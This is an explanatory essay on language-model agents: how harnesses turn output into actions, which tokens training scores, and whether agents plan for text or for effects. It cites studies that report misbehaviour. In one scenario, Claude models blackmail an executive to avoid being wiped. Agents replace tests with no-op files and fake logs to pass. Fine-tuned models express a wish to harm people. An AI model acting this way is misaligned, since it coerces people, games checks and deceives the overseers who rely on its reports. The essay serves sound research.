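# When a language model's outputs are actions: planning for text, planning for effects, and the safety arguments that depend on the difference

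## How generated text becomes an action

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes what is likely to come next. When such models first came into wide use, people read the output and decided what to do about it. Developers have since connected the same kind of model to software that looks for commands in the output, executes them, and feeds the results back to the model. Here, "agent" means the model together with this software. If the model outputs `rm notes.txt` in a coding agent, the software deletes the file, whereas a chat window would only display the line.

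When a model's outputs are actions, choosing a continuation (the text that follows a given beginning) also means choosing an effect in the world. People disagree about how much this changes. Some think the model is still a text predictor and only its surroundings are different. Others think that training on the results of actions turns it into something that plans for effects. A third group thinks we should focus on the consequences, whatever happens inside the model. The disagreement matters for safety because there are several reassuring arguments about language models, such as that a predictor has no means to act or no motive to. These arguments depend on the premise that the models only produce text.

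### What a next-token predictor computes

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. In its example, the model is given "So long and thanks for" and assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, a program draws one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. If "all" is drawn, the probability that the next word is "the" rises to 0.77.

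Real models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In symbols, the network computes

$$P_\theta(w_t \mid w_{<t})$$

where $w_t$ is the token at position $t$, $w_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\theta$ stands for the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. This is enough for answering questions, because answers are likely continuations of questions. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species* and the marker "A:", a good model gives "Charles" a high probability, and after "Charles" it gives one to "Darwin". By the same logic a command can be a likely continuation of a task.

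The network keeps nothing between requests, so it has only the text in the current one to work from. In Educated Guesswork's programming tutorial *Let's build a tool-using agent*, the author tells a simple chatbot that his shirt is blue and then asks what colour it is. The chatbot cannot answer until the surrounding program resends the whole conversation with each new question.

### The tool call and the loop around it

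A tool call is structured model output that specifies an action, such as a search, a shell command or a payment. Software called the harness recognises the call and carries it out. Lambert writes in *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today's Agents* that the model's "only power is emitting tokens".

The harness first places a description of each available tool in the prompt, ahead of the user's request, giving the tool's name, what it does and the arguments it takes. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) reproduces the entry for the shell tool in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The entry lists the command to run as a required argument, along with others such as the working directory and a time limit. The model processes this entry as it does any other text in its context. Developers have trained the model on many examples of tool use, so when a request calls for a command, the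 model is likely to continue with a well-formed call: a marker that opens it, the name of the tool, and the arguments in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. The exact markup differs between model families.

The harness checks the output for such a call. When it finds one, it reads the name and arguments, runs the matching function and appends the result, called the observation, to the text. The model then runs again on the whole text and produces either another call or a message to the user, which ends the loop. Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of calls before then, and each new prompt normally begins with the previous one unchanged.

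A language model generates a call token by token, but the environment changes only after the complete action, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) stress in *CAPO*.

The model's only contact with a tool is through text. The Educated Guesswork tutorial includes a function for turning on the heat that isn't connected to a heater. When the function returned a message that the heat was on, the model's reply to the user was that it had turned on the heat. When the function was changed to return an empty string, the model's reply was that it had no access to tools or devices.

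### A short transcript

Suppose a project folder contains two test files, and a user asks an agent to put them in a separate folder and run them. The table breaks the resulting text into segments. Its last two columns concern training, which the next part covers.

| Segment of the text | Where the tokens came from | What changed in the world | Scored if pretraining uses a recording | Scored in usual agent training |
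|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the `shell` tool | Harness | Nothing | Yes | No |
| Request to move the tests into a folder and run them | User | Nothing | Yes | No |
| `mkdir tests` | Sampled by the model | A folder exists | Yes | Yes |
| `exit code 0` | Supplied by the world | Nothing further | Yes | No |
| `mv test_load.py test_sum.py tests/` | Sampled by the model | Two files have moved | Yes | Yes |
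| `exit code 0` | Supplied by the world | Nothing further | Yes | No |
| `python -m pytest tests` | Sampled by the model | The tests have run | Yes | Yes |
| `4 passed in 0.03s` | Supplied by the world | Nothing further | Yes | No |
| Message that the tests are in place and pass | Sampled by the model | Nothing | Yes | Yes |

The network processes all nine segments as one sequence of tokens. It can compute a probability for `4 passed` just as it does for `mkdir tests`, but the harness samples only the second from the model. It stops sampling at the end of a call and inserts the true result. If it failed to stop, the model could go on to generate a plausible result itself, which is one reason executing an action differs from predicting it.

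The observation also contains much less than the machine's state. *ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) describes terminal output as a lossy projection of that state. It shows printed results, errors and exit codes but leaves out most of the file system and the running processes. After `mkdir tests`, for example, the output is only `exit code 0`, although the disk now has a new folder.

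### Which tokens training scores

Pretraining, the first and largest stage, takes existing text and adjusts the weights to make each next token more probable. The quantity it reduces is

$$L = -\sum_t \log P_\theta(w_t \mid w_{<t})$$

and the sum runs over every position. If a recording of the transcript above were in the training text, the commands and the results would count alike. The network would learn from one passage both what people type and how machines respond. Such recordings do go into training. For *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the Qwen team collected terminal recordings, tool-call logs and execution traces from public sources. Meta's developers put 3 million agent transcripts into an intermediate training stage for the coding model in *CWM* (2025) and had it predict both sides, although they left a random half of the observations unscored because these varied little.

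Later training stages usually don't train the model to predict the environment's responses. In supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates good examples, the standard practice is to compute the loss only on the agent's tokens. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models this way on 50,000 terminal transcripts in which observations made up about 45% of the tokens. Afterwards, the models predicted terminal output less well than before.

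Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts at a task. A checker scores each attempt, and the update makes the sampled tokens of better attempts more likely. In the experiments of Shrivastava and colleagues, an attempt scored 1 if the final tests passed and 0 if they did not. They started from GRPO, a widely used method that gives every sampled token in an attempt the same score (*Resolving Action Bottleneck*, 2026). In the transcript, `mkdir tests` and the closing message would get equal credit for a success.

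The training code keeps observations out of the training objective by multiplying each token's contribution by 1 if the model sampled it and by 0 if the environment inserted it. *ReToolSQL* (2026) explains that the observation remains in the context so that later commands can depend on it. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the usual reason for excluding these tokens, which is that rewarding or punishing the model for tokens it did not produce is meaningless.

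Some researchers now think that leaving observations unscored during training wastes information. Shrivastava and colleagues added a small training term for predicting terminal output, and Qwen3-8B's first-try success rate on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 2.70% to 5.17%. Zhang and colleagues scored observations during fine-tuning and found a gain after reinforcement learning in a model with 4 billion parameters (7.2% against 5.6%). With 8 billion parameters, the first-try rate was lower (11.0% against 12.3%), and results improved only when repeated attempts were allowed. *Model What Matters* (2026) scores selected observations. Leaving observations out is therefore a common convention, not a requirement for training agents.

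Shrivastava and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B's success on held-out tasks from 34.2% to 54.9% but barely changed how well it predicted terminal output. At least in small models, then, skill at acting can improve with little change in skill at predicting how the world will respond.

### Planning for text and planning for effects

The transcript allows two different answers to the question of why the model produced `mkdir tests`.

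It may have produced the tokens because of the text they lead to. Let $u$ be some property of the later text, for example that it contains a report of passing tests. A model plans for text if it favours a token $w$ because

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,u(w_{>t}) \mid w_{<t},\, w_t = w\,]$$

is high, in other words because text with that property tends to follow. What a token changes here is the text, which becomes one token longer.

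Or it may have produced the command because of the state it leads to. Let $s_k$ be the state of the machine before the $k$-th action, $a_k$ the action, and $h_k$ the text the model has to go on. The world moves to a new state according to $P(s_{k+1} \mid s_k, a_k)$. If $v$ is a property of states, such as the files being in the folder and the tests passing, a model plans for effects when it favours an action $a$ because

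$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,v(s_{k+1}) \mid h_k,\, a_k = a\,]$$

is high. For plans of several steps, $v$ applies to a later state. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, draw a matching line between outputs: plain text leaves the environment as it was, while structured actions query it or change it. Their distinction concerns what an output does. The two formulas concern what made the model produce it, and the word "because" in each refers to a cause inside the network.

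In the transcript, planning for text and planning for effects lead to the same commands. The harness reports results accurately, so `4 passed` appears when the tests have passed, and whatever makes one more likely makes the other more likely. Leaving out `mkdir tests` is bad for both kinds of planning, because `mv` then returns an error, which makes the later text worse, and leaves the files where they were. A model that didn't plan ahead might also write `mkdir tests`, because people often create a folder before moving files into it. A successful run is therefore consistent with all three explanations.

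Distinguishing planning for text from planning for effects requires a case where the reported result differs from the actual state. For example, the command `echo "4 passed"` prints the words without running any test. A model planning only for those words to appear in the text would have no reason to prefer the real test. But a model planning for text might still avoid the command if it aimed for a session that looks ordinary, because people seldom type such commands.

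Real cases are no easier to interpret. Lambert mentions a training project in which agents replaced test files with ones that do nothing and faked programs with simulated logs. This could be a preference for text that indicates success over success itself. It could equally be planning for an effect, the checker's verdict, because replacing a test file changes the state that the checker inspects. Such behaviour shows that something has gone wrong with the task, but determining which kind of planning produced it requires evidence from inside the network or a better-designed comparison.

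### Four senses of "text-only"

Arguments about whether language models are "only" text systems often go astray because the phrase can refer to four different things.

In one sense, "text-only" describes a model's output channel, and a model is text-only if people merely read what it writes. Connecting a tool ends this immediately, even if the network stays the same, as when a developer builds a harness around last year's chat model.

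The training signal can also be limited to text, so that training scores what the model writes but never the result of carrying it out. Connecting a tool doesn't change this, because a tool description is part of the prompt, and prompting, as Jurafsky and Martin point out, changes the context and the network's activations but not its weights. The signal stops being text-only when developers train the model on executed attempts. A model can also be trained on the results of actions and then deployed with no means of acting, for instance when a company trains it on terminal tasks and then offers it as a chatbot without tools.

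The phrase may also mean that the model represents text and not the world the text is about. Connecting a tool does not settle whether it does, and the question was open before tools existed. Shrivastava and colleagues argue that predicting terminal output well requires keeping track of which files exist and which tests broke. That is plausible, but they measured the accuracy of the predictions, which alone does not show what the network represents.

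The last sense concerns the horizon: a model is text-only if its computation at each step serves only the next token. Adding a tool doesn't settle whether this is true either, because the sampling procedure is the same with or without a harness.

Of the items on this list, planning for text requires only a horizon that extends past the next token. Planning for effects also requires some representation of the world's state, so a model that represents only text cannot do it, however many tools a developer connects.

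## The view that the model remains a text predictor

People who hold that an agent is still a text predictor can explain why it outputs `mkdir tests` without supposing that anything in the network has the goal of creating a folder. On their view, the network predicts how a document continues. This document is a record of someone working at a terminal, and a person in that position would create the folder. Proponents developed this idea in 2022 and 2023, when few models had tools. They call the network a simulator and the characters in its text simulacra.

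### The argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Connecting a harness to a model changes none of its weights.
2. With the weights fixed, the text alone determines the probabilities the network computes, whether or not software executes the result.
3. A network trained to predict human writing produces purposeful text by modelling whoever would have written it. An agent is therefore a character in the predicted text.
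4. When an agent seems to plan for an effect, the network is predicting how a planner with that aim would continue.

The claim about characters needs support, while the claims that the weights stay fixed and that the text determines the probabilities are undisputed. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) starts with a base model, which has only been pretrained. A developer gives it a prompt that describes a helpful assistant and includes some sample dialogue, so the most likely continuation is the kind of reply such an assistant would give. The conversation adds to the description, so a user can lead the model to play a quite different character. Science fiction has many AIs that attack people to save themselves, and a suitable prompt will bring out that character too.

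Their best illustration is the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, puts yes-or-no questions to it, gives up and asks for the answer. If the user then has the software generate that last reply again, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits all the earlier answers equally well. It had never settled on one. Shanahan and colleagues think the same holds for the character being played: the model maintains a distribution over characters, and the distribution narrows as the text grows. In symbols,

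$$P_\theta(a \mid h) = \sum_c P(c \mid h)\,P(a \mid h, c)$$

where $h$ is the text so far, $a$ is the next action and $c$ ranges over the characters who might be writing. This describes the model's behaviour, and Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether the network represents the characters explicitly. Goals enter only through the last factor. A programmer who wants the tests to run would type `mkdir tests`, so the command gets a high probability. The preference over states of the world, written $v$ earlier, belongs to the programmer in the text.

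Proponents often compare the network to the laws of physics. Those laws govern a student sitting an exam whatever the student's aims, and we don't blame the laws for a wrong answer. Similarly, a good predictor can continue text by agents with any goal, including incompetent agents.

One objection is that the predictor could have a goal of its own, to predict well. An agent with that goal might steer conversations towards text that is easy to predict, or resist being switched off. Proponents answer that pretraining does not encourage such a goal. The training text is fixed in advance, so the network's outputs cannot make the next passage easier to predict, and the loss depends only on each prediction's accuracy, not on its effects.

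Some critics object to the word "simulator" because predicting a text can take more than retracing its author's steps. For example, a document may give a hash, a scrambled code that is easy to compute from an input but very hard to reverse, and then give the input. The author had the input first, so retracing the author's steps doesn't help predict it. Defenders reply that "simulation" means producing text step by step from learned regularities, not re-enacting the writer's mind. This reply justifies the word but somewhat weakens their argument, because if prediction can require problem-solving that no character in the text is doing, some of the purposeful computation in a network may not belong to a character.

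The view is compatible with agents causing harm. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a role-played action has real consequences once the agent can use email or a bank account, and that a defrauded user would take little comfort from learning that the agent was only playing a role.

### What should be true if the view is right

If the model is still a text predictor, identical prompts should produce identical activations, whether the tool is real or, like the heating function in the Educated Guesswork tutorial, connected to nothing. Any difference in behaviour has to come from a difference in the text, such as an odd tool result. Agents told that a real environment was simulated, discussed in a later section, were given different text, so a change in their behaviour would not count against the view. But the same prediction holds for any network whose only input is text, including one trained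 entirely on the results of its actions, so confirming it gives the view little support.

A more informative prediction is that an agent's goals should vary with the character the text suggests. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study from Claude's developer, Anthropic, provides evidence on this from agents with tools. In its scenarios, a model handling company email learns that it is about to be wiped and that the executive responsible is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail. Nearly all of their harmlessness training had consisted of chat without tool calls, and the researchers concluded that in situations this training didn't cover, the models did what pretraining had made likely. On this account, the models treated the prompt as the opening of a drama and continued it with an AI that behaves as AIs in such stories do.

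Two of their results fit that diagnosis. In a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, although it still misbehaved often under its own name. The researchers also trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of the character it wants Claude to have, and on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail.

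A simpler explanation for the result with names is that safety training may just have tied good conduct to the word "Claude". The effect of the stories is harder to explain that way, but it would be expected if the model's choice of tool calls depends on what kind of AI the text seems to be about. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) bases a safety strategy on the related hope that people can choose what a predictor predicts.

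### The objection that agents also learn from results

Pretraining uses fixed text, which was the reason for thinking that a predictor's outputs are not chosen for their consequences. Reinforcement learning instead trains the model on attempts that are executed, so a command can become likely because it worked, even if hardly anyone who wrote the training text would have typed it.

Shanahan and colleagues anticipated this. They limited their claims to base models, said the effect of reinforcement learning was unclear, and allowed that the distinction between simulator and simulacra might start to break down. They still thought role-play was a useful description of fine-tuned models.

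Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour with no characters to draw on. Networks that started from random weights and saw no human games have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go. The question for language models is whether training on results builds goal-directed behaviour in this way or uses the characters already in the model.

### The reply that training selects a character

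In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) defend the second possibility. They argue that pretraining teaches a network to simulate many personas, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. It adds that the Assistant may combine fragments of many speakers and so inherit values that nobody chose.

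In the strictest version of this reply, further training works like evidence about who is speaking:

$$P(c \mid D) \propto P(D \mid c)\,P(c)$$

Here $P(c)$ is the weight that pretraining gives to a character and $D$ is the new training data. Characters who would have produced the data gain weight. Marks and colleagues consider this version too strong, but it accounts for some strange results they collect. Models trained to put security holes into code later expressed a wish to harm people. On the persona account, someone who sabotages code unasked is probably malicious, so the training raised the weight of malicious characters. When the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, the broad misbehaviour did not appear, although the code was the same. In another experiment, a model trained on statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German answered in German when told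 to be Pangolin, although it had seen no demonstrations.

Studies of models' internal representations also support this view. In GPT-4o, a feature that is active on quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining text controls much of the misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples, and suppressing the feature reduces that misbehaviour. Anthropic found that, in each of three models, the main dimension along which personas differ is how much they resemble an assistant, with consultants and analysts at one end and ghosts and hermits at the other. Marks and colleagues report that the same dimension exists in the models' pretrained versions, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

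*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) took directions for four traits from early checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B and added them to the activations of the finished, instruction-tuned model. The directions still shifted the model's behaviour. This is stronger evidence than the finding in *Whether, Not Which* (2026) that probes detect emotion equally well in base and instruction-tuned models, because a successful probe shows only that the information is present. Neither result rules out that later training also added something else.

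Marks and colleagues also argue that a network that can already model people pursuing goals has the machinery for an assistant, and that adapting this machinery during training should take less change than building a second kind of agency alongside it. They compare this to evolution, which reshaped one forelimb into many forms instead of growing new limbs.

### Evidence that training adds more than a character

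Some of the evidence against the view that the model only predicts text comes from Marks and colleagues themselves. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message that described two tasks, a dice problem and a plan to poison a city's water, and said a coin flip would decide between them. The message broke off just before the result, so the model had to continue the user's text, in which a fair coin should land on each side about half the time. The model chose the side that led to the dice problem 88% of the time and the other side 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, the trained model favoured the result that led to the task it preferred, while its base model typically stayed near even. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may leak into other voices, but they accept that a network doing this isn't purely predicting text.

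They also cite work that found features that appear in models only after later training, although in one study these were under 1% of all features. Small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seem to have gained abilities their base versions lacked. However, models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in pretraining data.

A network could even acquire a goal that none of its characters has. Marks and colleagues imagine a model trained to answer knowledgeably but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It simulates Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, but switches to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. Bob truthfully says he doesn't know, and Alice is never asked. The system as a whole conceals information it has, and studying either character would not reveal this.

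*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) accepts that persona selection roughly describes current models but argues that it will stop doing so as they are trained on results. In its example, a model reasons by producing an answer, writing "wait", producing a different one, repeating this, and choosing the best. The parts of the network that avoid repetition and compare answers have little to do with personality. A persona can still influence which answers the model produces and which it chooses, so a friendly robot fetching coffee would reject a plan that involves kicking a baby out of the way. But reinforcement learning rewards better searching, and there is no real character with superhuman abilities in the training text for a model to imitate. The essay offers no experiment, and a reader commented that traits reinforced during training would probably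 persist as ability grows.

Other critics expect training to distort the Assistant gradually. A character who starts out honest might come to consider convenient falsehoods acceptable because they help complete tasks. The resulting character would originate from a persona in the pretraining text but resemble none of the personas there, and it is debatable whether "selection" still describes this process.

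The most direct test so far does not settle this. Kutasov and colleagues found that the gains from constitution documents survived reinforcement learning in environments that target harmlessness, where the reward favors the desired character. The objection concerns environments where the reward and the character conflict, and the researchers do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat for reward there. Marks and colleagues expect that much more reinforcement learning would make agency outside any persona more likely to form. Their impression is that the persona model did not become a worse guide during 2025, when such training grew substantially, but they offer no measurement.

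Proponents are right that a network with fixed weights computes the same thing on a given prompt, whatever is connected to it, but this doesn't show what its training shaped that computation to bring about. Suppose developers train one copy of a network further on recordings of terminal sessions, and another on its own executed attempts, scored by whether the tests pass. After the same prompt, both copies may give `mkdir tests` the same high probability, and disconnecting the shell changes nothing in either. But the command is likely in the first copy because people type it, and in the second at least partly because it led to passing tests.

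## The view that training on outcomes makes a model plan for effects

People who think that agents plan for effects agree that connecting a shell to a finished network changes nothing inside it. They think the planning comes from training. When developers score a model on the effects of its commands, those effects shape its weights, and on this view the model learns to choose commands for their effects.

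### Closing the loop between acting and perceiving

An early version of the argument draws on active inference, a theory from neuroscience. According to the theory, brains reduce the difference between the sensory input they predict and the input they receive, either by revising the prediction or by acting to change the input. A person who expects a warm room and feels cold can stop expecting warmth or turn on the heating. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) describes how such an agent chooses an action. The agent supposes that it has reached its goals and infers which actions would most probably have led there, which makes planning a kind of prediction.

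Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, applied the theory to language models. They argue that even a chatbot acts on the world, because its text ends up on web pages, people carry out its plans, and other software takes its output as input. Some of the results reach the text that later models train on. In 2023 this feedback was slow and weak, because developers trained a new generation only about once a year and little of what one model had caused reached the training of the next. Kulveit and colleagues expected developers to strengthen and speed up the feedback by training on web text that includes earlier models' output, by fine-tuning on conversations with users, or by updating a model continuously on its own outputs and people's responses. They predicted that models would then learn to change the world to match their predictions, even if nobody intended it.

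The argument doesn't fully support that prediction. Even if an earlier model influenced the web page that a new one trains on, the page is still fixed text, so training gives the earlier outputs no credit for making it predictable. Kulveit and colleagues add that successive models must be similar enough to identify with one another, but that similarity doesn't give the earlier outputs credit either.

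Reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts, known as on-policy training, gives actions credit for what follows them, but it usually rewards passing a test rather than predicting accurately. If this training creates a drive to change the world, the drive should be towards results that score well, whether or not they are predictable.

### What teacher forcing leaves out

Pretraining uses teacher forcing, where the model predicts each token from the true text before it, regardless of what it would have written. Suppose a model training on the earlier transcript gives `mkdir tests` almost no probability. The loss on that command is high, but the training code still supplies the command and `exit code 0` before training the model to predict the `mv` line, so the model never encounters a missing folder. In on-policy training, if the model leaves out `mkdir tests`, `mv` returns an error and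 the whole attempt may score 0.

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) shows how supplying the correct answer during training can let a model avoid planning. The task uses a star-shaped graph with $d$ separate paths leading out from a centre. The model receives a shuffled list of the connections and the name of a goal at the end of one path, and has to write out the path from the centre to the goal. A program can solve this easily by tracing the path back from the goal. But under teacher forcing, only the first step requires looking ahead. Once the model has been given the correct first step, it can find every later step by looking up the next connection, without considering the goal.

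The models reached perfect accuracy on 200,000 training graphs. On new graphs of the same shape, they chose the right path about $1/d$ of the time, no better than guessing. Bachmann and Nagarajan then replaced the first step with a random neighbour of the centre. In nearly every setting, the models followed the path from that neighbour to its end, even when the goal was elsewhere. Even models trained from scratch learned the task when they had to write the path backwards from the goal. Hiding the earlier steps of the answer during training also worked on some of the easier graphs.

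Neither remedy was reinforcement learning, which might not have helped. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that learning a many-step computation from the first choice alone can take time exponential in the number of steps, because a partly correct computation still gives a wrong answer. The teacher-forced loss on the first choice identifies the correct one, but a reward at the end of an attempt shows only whether the model chose correctly. On-policy training therefore penalises a lack of foresight but doesn't necessarily make it learnable.

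On-policy training has a clearer advantage when the recordings don't show the best choice. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes a related problem, usually called exposure bias, in which a model trained only to continue correct text can make one mistake at run time that leads to many more. On-policy training includes such mistakes and what follows them.

### A choice between two commands

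Suppose that two commands can finish a coding task. Command A appears in 70% of human transcripts and leads to passing tests 20% of the time. Command B appears in 30% and leads to passing tests 90% of the time. A model that imitates the transcripts perfectly passes at the rate

$$J = 0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.41$$

More training on the same transcripts doesn't improve this, because the model already matches them.

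Reinforcement learning adjusts the logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. If $p_i$ is the probability of command $i$ and $r_i$ is its pass rate, the effect of its logit $z_i$ on the overall pass rate is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = p_i\,(r_i - J)$$

For A this is $0.7 \times (0.2 - 0.41) = -0.147$, and for B it is $0.3 \times (0.9 - 0.41) = +0.147$. Training lowers A's logit and raises B's. If each logit moves by exactly its gradient, the probability of B rises from 30% to about 37%, and the pass rate rises to about 46%. Repeated updates bring the pass rate close to 90%.

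The training code has no access to the pass rates, so it estimates the direction from samples. *Internalizing the Future* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes group-based methods in which the model makes several attempts at one task. The code subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If three of eight attempts pass, each pass gets a score of about 1.29 and each failure about −0.77.

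Training by imitation can also depend on outcomes. If developers keep only the transcripts that ended in passing tests, B makes up 66% of the remaining transcripts, and a model that imitates them passes about 66% of the time. The important difference is therefore whether outcomes affect which commands become more likely, which can happen with or without reinforcement learning.

### Habit or foresight

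This shows that B becomes likely because of its results, but not that the model represents those results when it chooses B. The gradient depends only on the probabilities and the pass rates, so training can favor any change inside the network that makes B more likely on such tasks. The model could learn a habit of outputting B for this kind of request without learning what B does, and so without planning for effects.

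To distinguish habit from foresight, an experimenter needs a new situation where B's usual effect changes and the model has enough information to predict the change. Say that A runs the tests directly, while B first deletes old build files, which often cause test failures in the training projects. In the new project, the model has just read a configuration file showing that the deletion step also removes data the tests need. A model with only a habit would still choose B, while one that predicts the effect would choose A or change the deletion step first. The experimenter should count only the first choice, because the error message from a failed run would be enough to prompt a switch.

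Conversely, the experimenter can give the model an unfamiliar tool whose description matches what B does. The model should treat this tool as it treats B if it is foreseeing effects, but not if it has only learned a habit tied to B's name.

Bachmann and Nagarajan's random-neighbour test follows the same logic, because the familiar continuation does not lead to the goal. Passing such a test would still not prove that a model plans for effects. A programmer who had read the configuration file would also avoid B, so a model that is good at predicting what programmers write would choose A too. Ruling out text prediction requires a case like the earlier `echo "4 passed"`, where the printed result differs from the actual state. A later section covers attempts to measure lookahead inside agents.

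### What general competence implies about world models

A habit can handle one kind of task, but it is harder to see how habits alone could handle a wide range of new goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a theorem in *General agents contain world models*. They define a world model as an approximation of $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.

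The theorem assumes that:

- the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, every state can be reached from every other, and the probabilities don't change over time
- the agent observes the full state and always makes the same choice given the same history and goal
- for every goal made of up to $n$ subgoals in sequence, or of alternatives between such sequences, its chance of success is at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best possible.

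It is then possible to calculate estimates $\hat P$ from the agent's choices alone, with error

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P = 0.9$, $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.045.

The proof extracts each probability through a series of bets. Suppose a command passes the tests with probability 0.9 and the agent has to run it 100 times. The agent's first action bets either that at most $k$ runs will pass or that more than $k$ will. A competent agent bets on more than $k$ when $k$ is small and on at most $k$ when $k$ is large. It switches near $k = 90$, and dividing that number by 100 gives the probability. An agent that had learned nothing about the command couldn't place these bets well.

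Richens and colleagues also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents violated the assumptions by failing completely at some goals, but the average error was low and shrank as they mastered longer goals. A second theorem covers agents that are optimal only for the immediate result of their next action. Their choices put no useful limit on any of the probabilities, so such agents don't need a world model.

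Language model agents don't fit the original assumptions well, because they choose at random among likely tokens and see only part of the machine's state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to both conditions, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. Otherwise an agent could toss a coin on every bet and reveal nothing. The result still requires that every state be reachable from every other, which fits poorly with an agent that can delete the only copy of a file or send a payment.

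The extension also depends on defining goals in terms of the real state. Cifuentes points out that if goals concern only what the agent observes, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. In the extreme case, every state looks the same and the agent can learn nothing from its observations. Developers set a goal about the state when they score an agent with a checker that inspects the files. If an agent trained only against checkers that read just the terminal output, its goal was about text, and the theorem gives less reason to expect it to know the real state.

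Even where the theorem applies, it does not show that the agent uses its world model to choose actions. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the policy encodes the model. The theorem also does not identify what the agent wants, because the experimenter supplies every goal. An accurate world model could exist in a system with no goals of its own, which is the hope behind the Scientist AI proposal, covered in a later section.

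The theorem also doesn't depend on how an agent was trained. Any agent that is competent enough has a world model, even if it learned only by imitating recordings. The theorem therefore supports the claim that capable agents represent more than text, but it doesn't show that training on outcomes makes them plan. *Qwen-AgentWorld* cites the result as a reason to train agents to predict the next state. If the theorem applies, though, a sufficiently general agent would learn to do this anyway, so separate training is justified only if it works better in practice.

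### Training models to predict what their actions will return

Several groups have trained models to predict the results of their own tool calls. In *World Modelling Improves Language Model Agents*, Guo, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues (2025) call their method DyMo, short for dynamics modelling. They first fine-tuned a small Cohere model to produce a tool call for a request and to predict the result of a given call, using examples from old run logs. During reinforcement learning, the model produced two calls per request, the environment executed both, and the update combined the usual reward with a loss on predicting the true results.

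On held-out requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool use, the success rate after reinforcement learning was 80.2% without result prediction and 86.7% with it in both training stages. After fine-tuning alone, the model was better at judging calls than at producing them. It predicted whether a call would pass with 93.6% accuracy, but only about 73% of its own calls succeeded.

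Guo and colleagues used this gap when running the model. The model proposes several calls and predicts the result of each, and a program executes only the call with the highest predicted chance of passing. The success rate rose from 84.3% with one candidate to 88.4% with 64. Here a predicted outcome clearly causes the action, because the program uses the predictions to choose the call. The improvement from training alone is harder to interpret, since learning to predict results may simply have taught the network more about which calls are well formed.

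The experiments covered single calls, and the "state" the model predicted was essentially the benchmark's pass or error message. The model also rejected many calls that would have worked.

Meta's Code World Model learned about effects in more detail. Its developers trained it on traces of more than 120 million Python functions, as well as the agent transcripts described earlier. Each trace alternates between a line of code and the values of the local variables after it runs. For a function that adds one to its input, the trace might go from `{"x": 3}` to `{"x": 3, "y": 4}`. *Debugging code world models* (2026) gives an example of this format, in which dots replace unchanged values. The finished 32-billion-parameter model predicted about 97% of intermediate states exactly. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, it solved 53.9% of problems in one attempt and 65.8% when it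 could generate several solutions and use tests to choose among them.

Those scores don't reveal what the traces contributed. A smaller experiment in *CWM* does, using models with 8 billion parameters and adding one kind of data at a time:

| Training data in the intermediate stage | Correct predictions of a program's output | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Records of code changes from GitHub | 44.6% | 18.6% |
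| The same, plus execution traces | 73.9% | 18.4% |
| The same, plus traces and agent transcripts | 74.5% | 22.1% |

The traces greatly improved prediction but didn't make the model better at fixing bugs. Shrivastava and colleagues found the reverse with reinforcement learning, so in small models either skill can improve without the other. The agent transcripts did help with fixing bugs, but they contain both actions to imitate and results to predict, and the experiment doesn't show which of these mattered.

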